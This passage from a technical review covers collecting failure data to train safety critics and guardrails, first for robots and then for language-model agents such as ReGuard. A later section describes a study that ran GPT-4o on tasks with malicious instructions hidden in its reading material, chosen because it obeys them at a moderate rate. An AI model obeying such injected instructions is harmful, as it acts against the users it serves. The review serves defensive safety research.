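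Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra episodes helped because, without them, the critic has to score actions unlike any in its data. Each training target depends on the critic's score for the action that the recovery policy would take next. If the buffer contains few such actions, those scores are mostly guesses, and their errors spread to earlier states. The extra episodes probably didn't help by adding failures, since the recovery policy tries to minimise harm.

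The robot arm that lifted a bag of sweets had the opposite problem, because its critic needed more of the task policy's actions. The two experiments suggest that a critic needs records of the task policy's actions, because the filter has to evaluate them, and of the recovery policy's actions, because the critic's training targets depend on them.

More unsafe data can also make a filter worse. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without letting it adapt to the filter's corrections. Safety fell to 97.5% for the object on a line and 98.4% for the car. They suspect the policy proposed more unsafe actions, and the resulting records filled the buffer and made a good filter harder to learn.

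The complete method also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to walk without entering a protected area representing the space around a person. It succeeded in 99.95% of episodes with the method and 80.37% without a filter. The researchers didn't repeat this test without the recovery policy's episodes, so the benefit of those episodes on a complex robot is unknown.

A less careful policy can supply more failures. Data from such a policy did better in the navigation test in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025). But the comparison changed both the number of failures and where they happened, so it doesn't show which mattered.

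An early version of the task policy could serve as the less careful one. Suppose it fails in 20% of episodes and the current version in 0.2%. If the early version controls 5% of all episodes, the overall failure rate is

0.05 · 20% + 0.95 · 0.2% ≈ 1.2%

A buffer of 500 episodes then holds about six failures instead of one. However, five of the six come from the early version, so they may be stale even though they are recent. The program could reduce this problem by letting the early version act for a while and then handing control to the current one. A failure after the handover shows a situation the current controller can't escape.

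### Comparison with action noise

The table compares these methods with action noise. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, because no experiment has compared them all on the same machine.

| Method | New kinds of failure | Realism | Physical risk | Needed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action noise | Some, mostly near the usual path | Depends on the type of noise | High on a real machine | A safe range for σ |
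| Separate buffers | None | Real, but may be stale | None | Recorded failures and their true share |
| Starts near weak points in a learned model | Some, where the model is accurate | As good as the model | Only while collecting the first data | Initial data and a definition of failure |
| Rehearsing hard conditions | Many, within the chosen range | As good as the simulator | None in simulation | A simulator and a range of conditions |
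| Searching for failures | Many, including unexpected ones | Often far-fetched | None in simulation | Realistic limits on the search |
| Recovery-policy episodes | Few | Real if collected on the machine | Low if the recovery policy is good | A working recovery policy |
| A less careful policy | Some, from its own mistakes | Real, but may not match current mistakes | High on a real machine | A policy that is competent but sometimes unsafe |

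Every program that Lipton, Ju, Eisele, Zhang, So and their colleagues trained also took some random actions, so the results show what these methods add to random exploration, not whether they can replace it.

Noise has the practical advantage of working from whatever state the machine is in. Rehearsing chosen conditions or restarting shortly before a failure requires placing the machine in an exact state, often while it is moving. A simulator does this instantly, but nobody can put a real Go2 back into the middle of a stumble. On real hardware, stored failures and recovery-policy episodes are the safest options, and a small amount of noise or a few staged failures can add examples of dangers that the simulator left out.

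If a designer combines several methods, they should record how each failure arose. They can then hold back some failures from every source and test the critic on each group separately. A critic that recognises nearly all the failures caused by noise but misses half of those from an early policy needs more data from early policies, even if its average accuracy is high.

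## When the actions are text

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which other software turns into a click, a payment or a turn of a steering wheel. The model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before picking each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Engineers call a safety controller for such an agent a *guardrail*. Most guardrails only detect and block unsafe actions. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that blocking can itself cause harm, because a driving agent that refuses to answer in front of an obstacle will hit it. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, has a safety critic and a recovery policy, like the robot controllers in earlier sections.

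### Random words and plausible mistakes

A designer can add noise to an agent by swapping in random tokens, raising the sampling temperature, or altering the text the model reads.

Almost any set of joint commands moves a robot somehow, but random tokens work badly because very few tokens make sense at a given point in a sentence. The Llama 3 models that ReGuard uses have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If each token has a 5% chance of being random, 64% of 20-token messages contain at least one random token. A shopping website would answer most such messages with an error, and a critic learns nothing about overspending from those errors.

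The *temperature* T controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. It replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose three sensible tokens have probabilities of 92%, 7% and 0.9%, and 128,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature to 1.2 increases the chance of a nonsense token from 0.1% to 2%, and at a temperature of 2 it is 90%. The exact figures will differ in real models, which don't spread the remainder equally, but a small increase in temperature can still take the output from too little variety to gibberish.

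ReGuard limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens that together reach 90% probability in the original model. This keeps the text plausible, but it can also remove the noise altogether, as in the example, where only the first token would remain. The data would then never include a mistake that the original model is unlikely to make, even if another model that the guardrail protects might make it.

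Altering the input avoids this trade-off because the model still writes every word, so its mistakes stay fluent and are ones it can really make.

### ReGuard

ReGuard's critic and recovery policy are the same network, a Llama model with about a billion parameters. A language model normally computes a number for each token and converts it into a probability. Pandya and colleagues retrained the network so that this number is a safety score, using the equation for distance critics with the safest next action. The recovery policy picks the token with the highest score. When an answer has more than one token, the margin changes only after the answer is complete and the world has responded, so the program applies no discount between tokens.

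Engineers often keep a retrained model's language coherent by penalising it for drifting from the original. Pandya and colleagues rejected this penalty because it would shift the scores, and a filter needs a score of zero to mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

In the driving task, the model reads a description of a simulated car's position and the obstacles around it, then answers A, B or C to steer right, straight or left. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The table shows results when each system steers the car by itself. An action counts as unsafe if the system's own recovery policy would fail after it.

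| System | Reached the goal | Failed | Safe actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| Controller that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |

ReGuard drove almost as well as the controller with exact information, but its critic passed 44% of the unsafe actions.

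Too few failures in the training data could produce such a result. The share of random actions started at 95% and never went below 5%. If it shrank by 30% every 20,000 training steps, as the settings suggest, it reached 5% a little before halfway through training. The buffer held only 5,000 records, which would be about 280 drives like the paper's example, a 90-metre drive with a decision every 5 metres.

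The paper does not test whether a shortage of failures caused the problem, and its other results make a general shortage unlikely. ReGuard still failed in 18.8% of drives after training, and at that rate 280 drives would include about 50 failures even without random actions. However, the controller with exact information also failed in 13.2% of drives, so some of those failures were probably unavoidable from the start, and informative failures may still have been scarce.

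Pandya and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the critic overestimates its own recovery policy. ReGuard's judgments of whether a state could be saved matched those of the controller with exact state information almost perfectly. ReGuard may therefore have learned what an ideal driver could survive, while its own driving was slightly worse. Retraining it with a larger buffer and different minimum shares of random actions would help separate the two explanations. The controller with exact information used the same random-action settings and a buffer of 500,000 records, but it also had a different network and better inputs, so comparing it with ReGuard doesn't show which explanation is right.

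The same experiments include a monitor trained on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next step would be a failure. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely improved success, because the monitor reacted too late for the policy to help. Lipton and colleagues' fear model had the same weakness in Cart-Pole when its horizon was too short.

In the shopping task, the agent could remove five items to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts and the untrained version of its model succeeded with five, a difference too small to mean much. In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver in full sentences, stepping in only when the driver's plan looked unsafe. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so this task tested only how well ReGuard could persuade a driver.

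### When every answer gets the same grade

Failures also become scarce when developers train a language model to be safe in the first place. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt, grades them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same grade, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

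Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones, if each answer is safe with probability p:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that an answer is safe | Groups of eight with both kinds |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

A model that becomes ten times safer, going from 99% to 99.9% safe answers, therefore gets about a tenth as many useful groups. The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the model answers safely only 1% of the time also gives 8% useful groups.

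The second case caused the problem in their experiments, where about half of all groups were entirely unsafe. GRPO often encourages exploration with a bonus for varied answers, but on difficult prompts the model only found more varied ways of being unsafe. To supply the missing safe examples, they also trained the model on a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. The share of safe answers during training rose from 24% to 50%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.2% to 14.4%, until two further changes to the training brought them down to 1.2%.

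Chen, Zhang and colleagues consider training largely finished on prompts that produce only safe answers. That is reasonable for a policy that no longer needs to improve on those prompts. But if a safety critic trained on the same answers, its data would contain no failures for those prompts, and it could forget how to recognize them while training on others. The study had no separate critic, so it could not measure this.

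### Restarting from a wrong beginning

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same loss of failures in mathematics. The failures here are wrong answers rather than safety failures, but the method resembles restarting a robot shortly before a fall.

The researchers had a small model attempt each of 7,500 problems 128 times. On 2,147 problems, it got between one and seven attempts wrong. For each of those problems, they cut off one wrong attempt at nine different points and had the model continue from each. They kept the beginning from which the model recovered closest to half the time, then trained the model to continue from there.

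The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the wrong beginnings gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, moderately difficult problems gave 44.0%. The target recovery rate mattered little, since targets of 25% and 75% gave average scores of 44.2% and 43.9%.

Training on the first set of beginnings from failed solutions eventually stopped helping, but a new set from the improved model raised the score to 45.0%. The model also became a little too ready to depart from correct reasoning. Giving it the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 20 for the original model.

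Such restarts are as easy with text as in a simulator, because copying the words puts the model back in exactly the same position. They are harder for an agent that uses tools. The program can easily restore the agent's conversation, but it can't easily reverse a payment or recover a deleted file unless the agent works in a simulated environment that can be reset.

### Adjusting the mix of failed attempts

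Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, also worked with wrong answers in mathematics and programming, not safety failures. Their method shows the model one of its recent attempts, without revealing whether it was right, and asks for a new solution. A feedback rule sets ρ, the share of these attempts that were successful:

ρ ← ρ · (1 + 0.8 · (0.8 − R) + 0.3 · max(0, R_old − R) + 0.05 · min(c, 3))

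R is the model's average reward when the attempt it sees is already correct. The model gets 1 for keeping the answer right and −1 for making it wrong, so the target of 0.8 means keeping it right 90% of the time. R_old is the previous value of R, and c counts how many updates in a row R has been below target. The program keeps ρ between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the model stays right 85% of the time, so R is 0.7. If R was 0.75 before and this is the second low result in a row, ρ rises to 0.36 and the model trains on fewer failures. If the model instead stays right 95% of the time, ρ falls to about 0.28.

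With this rule, the model averaged 64.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 60.2% for a fixed half-and-half mix and 59.8% for ordinary GRPO. Replaying only attempts from the start of training gave 60.5%, which is more evidence that a model learns more from fresh failures than from old ones.

The rule protects what the model already does well. A safety controller's designer might also want this, for instance to stop a critic from blocking too many harmless actions. But the rule can't maintain the supply of failures, because when there are too few failed attempts to fill the batch, the program adds successful ones.

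### Noise inside the network

Wang, Li and colleagues added noise to an agent's internal signals instead of its words in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (September 2026). During training, their method multiplies each signal in certain layers by 1 plus a small random number. This is closer to parameter noise than to action noise. Signals that strongly affect the training objective get less noise.

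The study measures how many tasks an agent still completes after someone compresses or disturbs its network. It doesn't measure safety or use the noise to collect failures. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, strong noise cut an ordinary agent's success from 57% to 19%. The success of an agent trained with the controlled noise fell from 60% to 30%. Training with equal noise on every signal gave no protection, and that agent's success was 18% under the same test.

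Too little noise gave no robustness and too much spoiled the training, much as with robots. Wang, Li and colleagues explain that agents are especially fragile because their commands must follow a strict format and one early mistake can ruin a long task. A designer who wanted failures from this kind of noise would therefore have to separate the dangerous failures from commands that make no sense.

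### Writing failures to order

Developers of guardrails often generate examples of failure instead of waiting for an agent to fail. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a program that picks a source of risk, a type of mistake and a resulting harm, then plans where in a task the mistake should happen. A language model writes the whole episode, and the same plan can produce a safe version and an unsafe one. The 15 sources, 21 types of mistake and 11 harms give 3,465 possible combinations, and the developers can check which ones their data lack. A robot's replay buffer doesn't give developers this control over rare kinds of failure.

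Well-behaved models are a poor source of bad examples. *UniGuard* (2026) used an uncensored model to write them because other models might refuse. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) ran an older model, GPT-4o, on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. GPT-4o was chosen because it obeys such instructions at a moderate rate, which gives both failures and successes. This is the text equivalent of letting a less careful policy act, and it carries the same risk that the failures will be out of date.

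Written examples also make it easy to choose the share of failures in the training data. *StepGuard* (2026) trains on 3,500 safe and 3,500 unsafe records. A guardrail trained on this even split will tend to overestimate the risk where unsafe actions are rare, unless it gets the same correction as a robot's critic trained on balanced batches.

After release, failure examples become scarcer again. *LiSA* (2026) addresses guardrails whose failures are known only from occasional user reports, too few for regular retraining. It leaves the guardrail's network unchanged and organises the reports into reusable guidance. In simple settings, a few warnings can be enough. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language models played five small games, received only a yes-or-no warning of danger, and reflected on the warnings after every three attempts. After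 nine attempts, the median number of warnings was zero in all five games for Claude Sonnet and in four for Gemini 3 Flash. An advantage of keeping lessons as text is that further training of the network can't overwrite them.

### Which robotics findings carry over

| Finding from robotics | Evidence for language models |
| --- | --- |
| A critic trained on outcomes can guard a separate task policy | ReGuard does this in simulated tasks |
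| Improvement removes useful failures from new data | Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove it for GRPO, which trains policies and not critics |
| Restarting near a failure restores useful data | Kim and colleagues found this in mathematics, with no test on safety failures |
| Fresh failures teach more than old ones | Two studies of wrong answers support it |
| A critic forgets dangers that leave its buffer | No direct test |
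| Random actions keep a critic accurate | No direct test, since ReGuard always trained with them |
| The failure rate can set the noise level | Untested, as it is for robots |

ReGuard's driving task would suit a test of how random actions affect forgetting, because the simulator can work out which actions are unsafe. Researchers could set aside a fixed group of unsafe actions, set the minimum share of random actions to 0%, 5% or 20% in different training runs, and have the critic rescore the group throughout each run. One training run took 66 hours on a single graphics card, so the experiment would cost far less than crashing a robot.
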